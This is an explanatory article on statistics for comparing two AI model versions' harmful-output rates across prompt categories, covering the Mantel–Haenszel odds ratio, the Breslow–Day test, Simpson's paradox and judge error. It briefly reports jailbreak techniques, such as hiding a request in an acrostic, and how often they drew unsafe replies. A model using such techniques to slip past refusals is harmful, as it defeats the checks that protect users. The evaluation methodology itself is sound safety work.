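# Comparing two models' harmful-output rates across prompt categories with the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio and the Breslow–Day test

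## Why two versions are compared within prompt categories

The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio combines several two-by-two tables of counts into a single measure of how far two groups differ. Statisticians usually run the Breslow–Day test alongside it to check whether the tables agree closely enough for one number to describe them all. Both procedures grew out of medical research, especially into the causes of cancer. When a company updates an AI language model, they can also help show whether the new version produces harmful output less often than the old one and, if so, whether the improvement holds for every kind of harm.

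An evaluator sends test prompts to both versions of a model. The prompts ask for things a model should not supply, in categories such as fraud, weapons or self-harm. A judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels each response harmful or safe. HarmBench is a public set of such prompts. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 398 of them in seven categories, from 22 prompts on general harm to 100 on copyright violations. Two language-model judges had scored every response on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues turned those scores into a yes-or-no outcome by passing a response only when both judges gave it full marks.

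Some evaluations already compare successive releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tests four models and their four successors on the same adversarial prompts, using 82,256 human ratings of how harmful the responses were.

### One category as a 2×2 table

Suppose an evaluator has these hypothetical counts for fraud prompts:

| Fraud prompts | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
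| New version | a = 144 | b = 656 | 800 |
| Old version | c = 60 | d = 140 | 200 |

The harmful-output rate, or failure rate, is the share of responses that the judge labels harmful. Here it is 18% for the new version (144 of 800) and 30% for the old (60 of 200). The risk difference, which is the new rate minus the old rate, is −12 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the new rate divided by the old rate, is 0.60.

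Odds put the harmful responses over the safe ones instead of over all of them. The new version's odds of a harmful response are 144/656, about 0.22, and the old version's are 60/140, about 0.43. Dividing 0.22 by 0.43 gives the odds ratio, which simplifies to a product of cell counts:

OR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/(bc) = (144 × 140) / (656 × 60) ≈ 0.51

A value below 1 means that the new version fails less often. The odds ratio here is 0.51, but the rate of harmful responses fell by two fifths, not by half. Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials*, warn medical readers against this misreading, because an odds ratio approximates a risk ratio only when the outcome is fairly uncommon, and it always exaggerates the effect. For a fall from 5% to 2.5%, the odds ratio is 0.49 and the risk ratio is 0.50.

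### How the prompt mix can reverse the totals

Now add a second category, weapons, and suppose that the two versions did not receive the same mix of prompts.

| Category | Old version, harmful | New version, harmful | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 60 of 200 (30%) | 144 of 800 (18%) | 0.51 |
| Weapons | 40 of 800 (5%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 0.49 |
| Total | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 149 of 1,000 (14.9%) | 1.58 |

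The new version has a lower harmful-output rate than the old one on both fraud and weapons prompts, but its total rate is about 50% higher. This can happen because the total rate is an average of the category rates, weighted by the number of prompts in each category. The total is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% for the old version and 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 14.9% for the new one. In both versions, fraud prompts produce harmful output far more often than weapons prompts do, and the new version received four times as many fraud prompts as the old one.

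Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and the textbook examples are mostly about patients or students. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of statistical reasoning in language models, includes datasets in which a drug looks beneficial overall but does harm within every age group. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), another such test, includes a university department that admits a smaller share of its applicants than another department does, but a larger share of both the science and the humanities applicants. The two departments attract different mixes of applicants, just as the two model versions received different mixes of prompts. This is a case of confounding, in which a third variable, here the category, affects the outcome and is unevenly distributed between the groups.

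An evaluator who writes a fixed test set can avoid an uneven mix of prompts. This is much harder when users choose the prompts or when the test set has grown between releases. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), which analyses users' attacks on defended language models, compares success rates between types of attack only after adjusting for the model, difficulty level and set-up, because these all varied with the type of attack.

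Stratifying is the simplest such adjustment. The evaluator compares the versions only within each category (a stratum) and then combines the comparisons. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, a weighted average of the category odds ratios, is 0.51 in the example, compared with 1.58 from the totals. Stratifying adjusts only for differences in the mix of categories. If the new version's fraud prompts were more cunningly worded than the old version's, the comparison within fraud would still be unfair. A category that only one version answered contributes nothing to the combined odds ratio.

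### When both versions face the same mix

Suppose instead that each version answers 1,000 fraud prompts and 1,000 weapons prompts, at the same rates as before. The old version now gives 350 harmful responses in 2,000 (17.5%) and the new one 205 (10.25%). The new version now has the lower overall rate, as it does in each category, because both versions answer the same mix of prompts. Glimm (2026) proves the equivalent result for clinical trials in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect*. If the same fraction of patients in every stratum receives the treatment, the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of strata, and the stratified estimate of the risk difference equals the difference between the overall rates. Here that difference is −7.25 percentage points, halfway between −12 for fraud and −2.5 for weapons.

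When both versions answer the same mix of prompts, pooling summarises the results without correcting anything, and the summary still depends on the mix the evaluator chose. If both versions had answered 200 fraud and 800 weapons prompts, the overall harmful-output rate would have fallen from 10.0% to 5.6%. With 800 fraud and 200 weapons prompts, it would have fallen from 25.0% to 14.9%. The apparent improvement is 4.4 percentage points with the first mix and 10.1 with the second, although the models are the same.

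The odds ratio of the totals can also differ from the odds ratios within categories when no confounding remains. In the balanced example it is 0.54, which lies outside the range of the two category figures, 0.49 and 0.51. Schnuerch and colleagues describe this property, called non-collapsibility. When the strata differ in their underlying risk, the odds ratio of the totals is generally closer to 1 than the odds ratios within strata, even if those are all the same. The gap can be very large. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a letter-counting task on which accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3% once the models reasoned at length. The odds ratio is about 36 when calculated from the totals and 266.1 when pooled within the 30 combinations of model and test item. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader given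 only one cannot work out the other.

Even when the prompt mix is identical and the totals are fair, it is worth keeping the categories, mainly because an average can combine very different changes. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) ran 300 HarmBench prompts on several variants of one model, Mistral-Large. The variant labelled "Helpful" complied with 35.0% of the prompts, and the one labelled "SA" complied with 20.7%. On chemical and biological prompts, the rate fell from 26.8% to 3.6%. On cybercrime prompts, it fell from 43.3% to 35.8%, a change that chance could easily produce (p = 0.377), so a reader who worries about cyberattacks learns little from the overall figure.

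Averages can also hide a deterioration. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. The aggregate results showed no such spillover, but separating ambiguous from unambiguous contexts revealed significant deterioration in the ambiguous ones for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, which is a slightly loose use of the term. If the questions are the same before and after training, a difference in the mix of contexts cannot explain the result, and results from the other contexts probably diluted or offset the losses.

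### Where the methods come from

In 1954 William Cochran published a way to test for a difference across several 2×2 tables at once. He was addressing the problem that evidence often comes from separate groups, such as different hospitals or age groups, each too small to be conclusive alone and too different from the others to merge into a single table. In 1959 Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel addressed the same problem for retrospective studies of disease, in which researchers compare people who are already ill with people who are not, and look back for a cause such as smoking. They proposed a very similar test, along with the pooled odds ratio. Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* that Cochran held only the size of each group fixed, whereas Mantel and Haenszel also held fixed the total number of cases in each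 table. The two formulas differ slightly in the denominator, and the name Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) test now covers both.

Neither paper settled what to do if the odds ratio varies from table to table. Norman Breslow and Nicholas Day gave a test for such variation in their 1980 textbook on case-control studies of cancer.

Researchers in this line of work nearly had to use the odds ratio. If they recruit 200 patients and 200 healthy people, they fix the rate of illness at 50%, so the sample can't show how common the illness is, but it can still be used to estimate the odds ratio. Similarly, randomly discarding nine tenths of the safe responses in the fraud table raises the failure rates to roughly 69% and 81% but leaves the odds ratio, ad/(bc), at about 0.51. *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure Revisited* (Fidler and Nagelkerke, 2013) suggests that epidemiologists adopted the procedure because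 it treats cause and outcome symmetrically and because anyone can follow it without advanced mathematics. The paper adds that a single adjusted odds ratio makes sense mainly when the odds ratio is the same in every stratum. An AI evaluator starts from prompts and observes the failure rates directly, and so can choose another measure.

The methods spread from epidemiology to meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, and to randomised trials. Random assignment deals with confounding in a trial, much as a shared prompt set does in a model comparison. Trial statisticians therefore stratify for precision, since patients at different sites or stages of disease have different prospects whatever treatment they get. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance describes CMH methods as estimating an effect that is assumed to be constant across subgroups. Qiu and colleagues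 object that randomisation gives no reason to assume the effect is constant, and they show that the Mantel–Haenszel risk difference has a valid interpretation even when the effect varies.

### Present use on language models

Medical researchers use the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio together with the Breslow–Day test, but as of December 2026, no published safety evaluation appears to use the pair to compare versions of a model across harm categories.

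Some studies do already use the pooling half of the method. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, reports the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio with the underlying language model as the stratum. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) pools four models into an odds ratio of 1.70 and checks whether the models agree using I², a measure from meta-analysis of how much results vary beyond chance. Stewart and colleagues borrow the method from educational testing and apply it to a safety benchmark, but for a different purpose. For each HarmBench prompt, they compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's models of similar overall refusal ability, to find prompts that the two developers' models handle differently.

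The closest example of using both methods together comes from software engineering. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) compared how often a coding agent abandoned a task when working alone and how often two agents did so in a shared workspace. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the odds of abandoning the task were 13.7 times as high for the lone agent (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 48). To check whether the odds ratio differed between combinations, they used Tarone's test, a corrected form of the Breslow–Day test, and got p = 0.92. This is weak evidence that the effect is uniform, because the dataset has only 45 abandoned runs, five of them from the paired agents, and with so few the test would miss all but very large differences.

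Safety evaluators mostly use other methods. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) uses McNemar's test to compare paired answers to the same request, separately for each model and each way of rewriting the prompts. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* fits a regression model to its harm ratings. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) comes closer to the Mantel–Haenszel and Breslow–Day approach. It reports odds ratios and risk differences for unsafe responses, then adds an interaction term to a logistic regression to see whether the effect of a question's framing depends on the format of the conversation. Fidler and Nagelkerke show that a logistic model without such an interaction has one odds ratio for all strata, so testing the interaction, like the Breslow–Day test, checks whether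 the odds ratio is the same across strata.

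## Building the tables: choosing categories and checking the labels

The pooled odds ratio and any test of whether the odds ratio is the same across categories use only the four counts in each category's table. Mistakes in grouping the prompts or labelling the responses therefore carry through to the results, and the later calculations don't reveal them.

### Choosing the categories

An evaluator should fix the categories before looking at any results, because with enough ways of grouping the prompts, some grouping will show a large change by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested small open models before and after fine-tuning them on harmful advice. In a pilot, two of seven dimensions of behaviour shifted clearly. Kaplan chose those two for the main study but wrote new questions for them. On self-interested behaviour,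 the share of well-behaved answers fell by about 18 percentage points in the pilot and by 12 on the new questions. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks a dimension because it showed a large effect. An evaluator who notices a striking subgroup in the results can likewise write new prompts to test it.

Coarse categories can hide changes just as overall totals can. In the same pilot, the overall score across all seven dimensions did not change. A single "illegal activities" category could likewise hide better results on drugs and worse results on fraud.

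Finer categories give less precise estimates because each contains fewer prompts. Kaplan's main study included only 35 harmful requests, so it could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 percentage points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Small categories can also end up with no harmful responses, which makes ad/N and bc/N both zero and drops those categories from the pooled odds ratio. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), a language model judged six models' answers to HarmBench's 25 harassment prompts and labeled none of them harmful.

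Each prompt must belong to exactly one category. Otherwise some responses count more than once, and the result looks more certain than it is. Harm categories often overlap. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for harmless-sounding tasks that lead AI agents to cause harm. Each scenario has only one designated cause but can carry several of the ten harm labels, so the scenarios could be stratified by cause but not by harm.

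The category also has to come from the prompt, since a safe response contains no harm to classify. The harm in a response does not always match the prompt's category. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people label 1,250 prompts and responses separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Of the responses with violent content, 42% answered prompts that the annotators had rated free of violence. A violent response to a fraud prompt still counts as harmful in the fraud table.

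Evaluators can group prompts by topic or by attack technique, and the choice makes a large difference. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied 21 techniques for disguising a request to a set of risky Chinese queries and sent the resulting 8,877 prompts to four models. Average rates of unsafe responses ranged from 18% to 24% across seven topics. Across techniques, they ranged from about 6% for prompts that tell the model not to refuse to 91% for prompts that hide the content in an acrostic. (Some techniques suited only some of the queries, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.) An uneven mix of techniques would therefore confound a comparison of two models far more than an uneven mix of topics.

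Readers of a safety report, though, mostly want to know about topics. If both versions answer the same prompts, the techniques are balanced between them and topic is the natural choice. If the techniques differ between versions, the evaluator needs to stratify by both topic and technique, which leaves few prompts in each table. Seven topics crossed with 21 techniques make 147 tables, so even 8,877 prompts per version would average only 60 per table.

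However the prompts are grouped, a vague hint and a full set of instructions count the same in a 2×2 table if both are labeled harmful. In Yang and colleagues' data, illegal activities had the lowest unsafe rate of the seven topics but the highest rate of responses that would be of practical use to a wrongdoer. An evaluator who cares how useful a harmful response is has to include that in the definition of "harmful" before the judging starts.

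### Responses without a usable label

Some responses are empty, and some verdicts are missing or unreadable. Published studies handle these cases differently. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts a failed or unreadable verdict as a safety failure, while Jung and colleagues count a missing verdict as not harmful. Zhang excludes unreadable verdicts. Yang and colleagues count empty responses as safe and exclude disputed ones. Any of these rules is defensible, but an evaluator must choose one in advance and apply it to both versions.

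The same rule can affect the two versions differently. In his main experiments, Kaplan discarded any reply in which the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning, then asked the question again. The original model almost never ran out, but two of the fine-tuned models did so at least once on 30% and 40% of the questions. In a later experiment, Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off and made the model answer. A model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice then showed a drift of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 1 under the discard rule, which suggests that discarding the longest replies had hidden part of the change.

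Missing labels are rarely a random sample, either. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, found that the responses one judge's built-in safety filter refused were mainly ones that did violate the standard. Refusing the same share of harmful responses from both versions leaves the odds ratio unchanged, for the same reason that losing safe responses at random does, but refusing different shares changes it. Missing labels can also cluster in a few categories. Of the 465 responses that Yang and colleagues classed as disputed, 365 came from two techniques that involve encoded text.

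It is sensible to report the number of unusable responses for each version and category, and to recalculate the tables twice, once counting all of these responses as harmful and once counting them all as safe. Zhang tested the unreadable verdicts, 4.6% of the total, both ways and reports that the main conclusions held.

### How a fixed judge distorts the odds ratio

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If a version's true failure rate is π, the rate the judge reports is

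observed rate = sensitivity × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

Suppose a reasonably good judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 3% of safe ones. The old version of the model gives harmful responses to 30% of fraud prompts and 2% of self-harm prompts, and the new version has exactly half the old version's odds of a harmful response in each category.

| Per 1,000 responses | Truly harmful | Harmful and flagged | Safe but flagged | All flagged |
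|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, old version | 300 | 270 | 21 | 291 |
| Fraud, new version | 176.5 | 158.8 | 24.7 | 183.5 |
| Self-harm, old version | 20 | 18 | 29.4 | 47.4 |
| Self-harm, new version | 10.1 | 9.1 | 29.7 | 38.8 |

The true odds ratio is 0.5 in both categories, but the judge's labels give about 0.55 for fraud and 0.81 for self-harm. Most of the flagged self-harm responses are safe, and the new version has about as many of these as the old one, which moves the odds ratio toward 1. With enough data, the Breslow–Day test would reject a common odds ratio because the label-based odds ratios differ, even though the true ones are equal.

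The false positives cause nearly all of the distortion. If the judge still missed a tenth of the harmful responses but never flagged a safe one, the observed odds ratios would be 0.51 and 0.50. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) shows algebraically that when false positives are negligible and the outcome is rare, each group's observed odds are roughly sensitivity × π, so the sensitivity cancels in the odds ratio. That paper's argument for reporting odds ratios is reasonable because its judge made very few false positives, but the argument would not apply to the judge in the table.

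Kaplan's more general argument, that a fixed judge's biases cancel when it rates a model before and after a change, is partly right. If the two versions are equally harmful, their observed rates will be equal on average, whatever the judge's errors. False positives also cancel in the risk difference, because subtracting one observed rate from the other leaves the true difference multiplied by the difference between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, here 0.87. The observed fall would thus be 10.7 percentage points instead of 12.4 in fraud, and 0.86 instead of 0.99 in self-harm, 13% smaller in both. Kaplan measures change in percentage points, where the argument mostly holds. A fixed judge preserves the direction of the odds ratio, but not its size.

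The same error can also hide an increase in harmful output. If the self-harm failure rate rises from 2% to 6%, the true odds ratio is 3.13, but the judge's labels show a rise from 4.7% to 8.2%, an odds ratio of about 1.80. With 300 responses from each version, correct labels would give 6 harmful responses against 18, and a chi-square test would give a p-value of about 0.01. The judge's labels would give about 14 against 25, with a p-value of about 0.07. Many evaluators would then report no significant change, even though the rate of harmful output had tripled.

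### How much real judges differ

A false-positive rate of 3% is at the low end of what researchers find. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models as judges of conversations with AI companions and found false-positive rates from 3% to 90% on harmless conversations, with GPT-5.4 at 26%. These conversations were probably harder to judge than a plain refusal, but safety tests also commonly include harmless answers to dangerous-sounding questions.

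A single judge's error rates also vary by category. When Hu and colleagues compared a GPT-5 judge with their human labels, it wrongly flagged 118 of 1,217 responses without violence (9.7%) but only 23 of 1,192 without sexual content (1.9%). It caught 21 of the 33 violent responses and 24 of the 58 sexual ones. With those error rates, if one model's true failure rate were 5% and the other's true odds of failure were half as large, the judge's labels would give an odds ratio of about 0.88 for violence and 0.75 for sexual content, instead of 0.5. Prompting technique also affects error rates. Yang and colleagues found that acrostic prompts made all seven judges they tested miss more unsafe responses.

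The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge model. Zhang collected six models' responses to 400 HarmBench prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4-6 judge every response under 12 judge prompts. Half of the judge prompts asked for a separate assessment of each claim in the response, and the rest asked for one overall verdict. Within each group, half gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings, and all 12 judge prompts used the same definition of harm.

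DeepSeek V3's harmful-output rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge prompt. GPT-4.1's moved by only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the variation came from rewording, which alone moved DeepSeek V3's rate by as much as 20.1 points. The categories differed greatly:

| HarmBench category | Average harmful-output rate | Range across 12 judge prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 17.5% | 39.6 |
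| Misinformation | 7.3% | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 5.5% | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 15.0% | 3.5 |
| Illegal activities | 3.4% | 3.1 |
| General harm | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The range for copyright is especially wide, probably because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. Some of the smaller ranges are also worrying for odds ratios. For illegal activities, the range is nearly as large as the average rate.

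The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under every judge prompt, but the middle ones did not. When Zhang resampled the test prompts, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 swapped order between at least two judge prompts in 83.6% of the resamples. Zhang's published rates imply that GLM-5's odds of a harmful response were 1.80 times Sonnet's under one judge prompt and 0.87 times under another. Two successive versions of one model may well have harmful-response rates about as close as those two models' rates. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge prompt is best. At a minimum, an evaluator has to use the same judge prompt for both versions, and a comparison with last year's published figures means little if the judge prompt has changed since.

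Changing the judge model can have an even larger effect. Jung and colleagues ran 250 scenarios against each of four AI agents, and two judges assessed the same recordings. These are the harmful-outcome rates for two of the agents, with the odds ratios they imply (GPT-5.6 Sol's odds divided by Claude Opus 4.8's):

| Who judges | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.0% | 16.4% | 4.3 |
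| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.6% | 19.6% | 1.3 |
| Harmful if either judge flags it | 50.0% | 28.4% | 2.5 |
| Harmful only if both flag it | 19.6% | 7.6% | 3.0 |

The GPT agent looks far more dangerous than the Claude agent under one judge, with an odds ratio of 4.3, but under the other judge the odds ratio is only 1.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Each agent faced its own set of scenarios, so neither odds ratio is a clean comparison of the two agents. That can't explain why the judges' results differ, though, because both judges labelled the same recordings. Claude Opus 5 was the stricter judge for every agent except the Claude one. This would fit leniency towards models from the judge's own developer, but without human labels we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

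Jung and colleagues use the last rule for their main results. Requiring agreement removes false positives but adds missed cases, which is a good tradeoff for an odds ratio when harmful output is rare. Stewart and colleagues pass a response only if both judges give it full marks, which reduces missed cases but adds false positives.

### Checking and correcting the labels

Adding another judge can't replace human labels, because judges tend to miss the same things. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) had people label 200 responses and identified ten harmful ones as "confident misses". GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one of the ten and missed the other nine. Human labels are imperfect too, since the two annotators disagreed on 29 of the 200 responses.

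The human sample should cover every category and both versions, and the annotators should not know which version produced a response or how the judge labeled it. A random sample wastes effort where harm is rare, because 200 responses at a 2% failure rate would include only about four harmful ones. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) oversampled unsafe outcomes in its blind check of 185 responses. An evaluator who oversamples has to reweight the sample to the true proportions before calculating the judge's error rates.

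Labelling responses from both versions doubles the work, but the judge's error rates may differ between them. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which concerns judges of whether an agent completed its task, points out that a judge can apply the same standard to every version and still catch a smaller share of the new version's successes, because the new version solves tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise. A safety judge would likewise miss a larger share of the new version's remaining harmful responses if they were subtler than the old version's.

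Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison worse. On biology questions from an academic benchmark, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Two versions of one model will usually be more alike than these two unrelated models, but an evaluator can only find out whether the judge's error rates are similar by labelling some responses from each.

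The usual correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, solves the earlier equation for π:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the old version's self-harm responses this gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, the true rate. In practice the evaluator has only estimates of the error rates. If the judge flags 6 of 200 safe responses, the estimated false-positive rate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. At 1.4% the corrected failure rate would be 3.8%, and at 6.4% it would be negative. An odds ratio computed from such estimates is close to meaningless. Estimating the false-positive rate to within half a percentage point would take about 4,500 safe responses.

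In a category like this, having people read every response that the judge flags takes much less work, since the judge flags only about 86 responses when each version produces 1,000. Removing the false positives brings the odds ratio back to 0.50, provided that the judge misses the same share of harmful responses from both versions. That condition is hard to verify because the missed cases are scattered among more than 1,900 unflagged responses.

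If an evaluator does use corrected rates, the interval around them has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, does this with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation thousands of times. Each round resamples the papers under review, draws new values for sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) from the range consistent with the human labels, and applies the correction again. To compare two model versions, an evaluator would resample prompts instead of papers, keep both versions' answers to each prompt together, and recalculate the odds ratio at the end of each round.

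Recent work offers steadier estimators. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives formulas for the added uncertainty in the Rogan–Gladen estimate and compares it with prediction-powered inference. Prediction-powered inference starts from the harmful share in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the gap between the judge's rate on all responses and its rate on that sample. Fiedler used a version that gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable. In the biology example, this version got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with separate error rates for each model, gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates failure rates by combining human and judge labels with limits on how bad the judge can be. *Noisy but Valid* (2026)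 uses a small human-labelled set to test a model's failure rate despite an imperfect judge.

None of these methods can make up for a poor judge. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and weakening the claim when they are low or differ between models. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignment, presents the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis. This is a reasonable default when the human sample is small. Categories where the judge finds no harmful outputs need particular care. *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that one can infer almost nothing about the true rate from a near-zero rate if the judge has low sensitivity, so the true rate for HarmBench's harassment prompts may be higher than Zhang's table suggests.

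Corrected rates can go back into a 2×2 table as estimated counts, but the standard formulas for the pooled odds ratio's confidence interval and for the Breslow–Day test would then overstate the evidence, because they assume that each cell is an observed count. The bootstrap avoids this by repeating the correction in every round.

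## Computing the pooled odds ratio and its test

Suppose the old and new versions of a model each give 400 responses in each of four categories, and the labels are correct. In every category, the new version's odds of a harmful response are about half the old version's.

| Category | Old version, harmful | New version, harmful | Odds ratio | ad/N | bc/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 80 of 400 (20%) | 44 of 400 (11%) | 0.494 | 17.60 | 35.60 |
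| Self-harm | 40 of 400 (10%) | 21 of 400 (5.25%) | 0.499 | 9.45 | 18.95 |
| Weapons | 20 of 400 (5%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 0.487 | 4.75 | 9.75 |
| Fraud | 120 of 400 (30%) | 71 of 400 (17.75%) | 0.504 | 24.85 | 49.35 |
| Total | 260 of 1,600 | 146 of 1,600 | | 56.65 | 113.65 |

For now, we treat all 3,200 responses as independent, as if each version had received its own random sample of prompts. If the versions shared prompts, the pooled odds ratio would be the same, but its margin of error would change.

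### The formula and its weights

In the cybercrime table, a = 44, b = 356, c = 80 and d = 320, so ad/N is 44 × 320 / 800 = 17.6 and bc/N is 356 × 80 / 800 = 35.6. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio adds up each quantity over the categories and then divides:

OR_MH = Σ(ad/N) / Σ(bc/N) = 56.65 / 113.65 ≈ 0.498

The pooled odds ratio is a weighted average of the category odds ratios. Each category's weight is bc/N, because ad/N equals the category's odds ratio, ad/(bc), multiplied by bc/N. Fraud gets 43% of the weight, cybercrime 31%, self-harm 17% and weapons 9%.

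The weights differ this much even though every category has the same number of prompts. When both versions give equally many responses, bc/N is half the number of harmful responses from the old version, multiplied by the share of the new version's responses that are safe. Most of the weight therefore goes to the categories where the old version failed most often. Categories with few failures get less weight, which makes statistical sense because they give only rough estimates of the odds ratio. In *Classical Methods of Analysis of Grouped Data*, a chapter of their 1980 textbook, Breslow and Day note that these weights are close to the ideal ones for precision when the odds ratio is near 1. They also work well here, since averaging the logarithms of the odds ratios with weights chosen purely for precision, a method Barnet Woolf proposed in 1955, changes the pooled value by less than 0.001.

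Weighting categories by precision does not account for how much each one matters. Mantel and Haenszel (1959), in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, considered weighting by importance, but a study rarely contains the information needed to do so. They offered their formula as a compromise and thought its weights reasonable for both precision and importance. Those weights are harder to accept in a safety evaluation, where a harmful answer about weapons may matter far more than one about fraud. If the new version had failed on 20 weapons prompts, the same number as the old one, the pooled odds ratio would still have been 0.54. When the true odds ratios differ across categories like this, the pooled value is an average that depends on the weights.

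### Many small categories

The formula also works when there are many categories with only a few responses in each. Let the old version's true failure rate in a category be p₀ and the new version's p₁, with n₀ and n₁ responses. Over repeated samples, ad averages n₁p₁ × n₀(1 − p₀), and bc averages n₁(1 − p₁) × n₀p₀. Dividing the first average by the second gives the category's true odds ratio exactly, even if each version gave only one response. The estimate from a single small category is very noisy, but if all the categories share one odds ratio, the noise averages out as more categories are added to the sums.

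The usual logistic regression model has one coefficient for the version and a separate intercept for each category, which represents how often the old version fails there. With a few large categories, the model gives almost the same odds ratio as the Mantel–Haenszel method. But when there are many small categories, each intercept is estimated from only a handful of responses, and the errors in the intercepts push the estimated odds ratio away from 1.

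In the extreme case, a category has one response from each version and is informative only if exactly one of the two is harmful. Suppose that only the new version's response is harmful in 30 categories and only the old version's in 60. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 30/60 = 0.5. The regression gives all 90 categories the same fitted table, in which the new version's response is harmful with probability 1/3 and the old version's with probability 2/3. This means a = d = 1/3 and b = c = 2/3, so the odds ratio is (1/3)² / (2/3)² = 0.25, the square of the right answer.

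*Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, a later chapter of Breslow and Day's textbook, shows how the bias shrinks as the strata grow. With two cases and two controls in each stratum, ordinary logistic regression estimates a true odds ratio of 2 as about 2.5. With ten of each, the estimate is only about 4% too high, although for a true odds ratio of 10 it is still about 15% too high. Harm categories usually contain dozens or hundreds of prompts, so the bias should be small for an evaluator who prefers logistic regression. It becomes a concern when strata are small, as when the evaluator crosses topics with attack techniques or makes every prompt its own stratum. Conditional logistic regression avoids the problem by holding the number of failures in each stratum fixed.

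### The confidence interval

Mantel and Haenszel gave no confidence interval for their odds ratio because they thought the computation too laborious to be worthwhile. In 1980, Breslow and Day still called the lack of a robust variance formula the method's only major drawback. James Robins, Breslow and Sander Greenland published one in 1986, and statistical software now uses it. SAS's *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Statistics*, a page of that company's software manual, sets out the calculation. For each category, define

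R = ad/N, S = bc/N, P = (a + d)/N, Q = (b + c)/N

The variance of the logarithm of the pooled odds ratio is then

Var(ln OR_MH) = ΣPR / [2(ΣR)²] + Σ(PS + QR) / [2(ΣR)(ΣS)] + ΣQS / [2(ΣS)²]

In the example, ΣPR is 25.73, Σ(PS + QR) is 82.55 and ΣQS is 62.02. The three terms are 0.00401, 0.00641 and 0.00240, which add up to 0.01282. The standard error is the square root of this sum, 0.1132, and the 95% interval is

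0.498 × exp(±1.96 × 0.1132), or about 0.40 to 0.62

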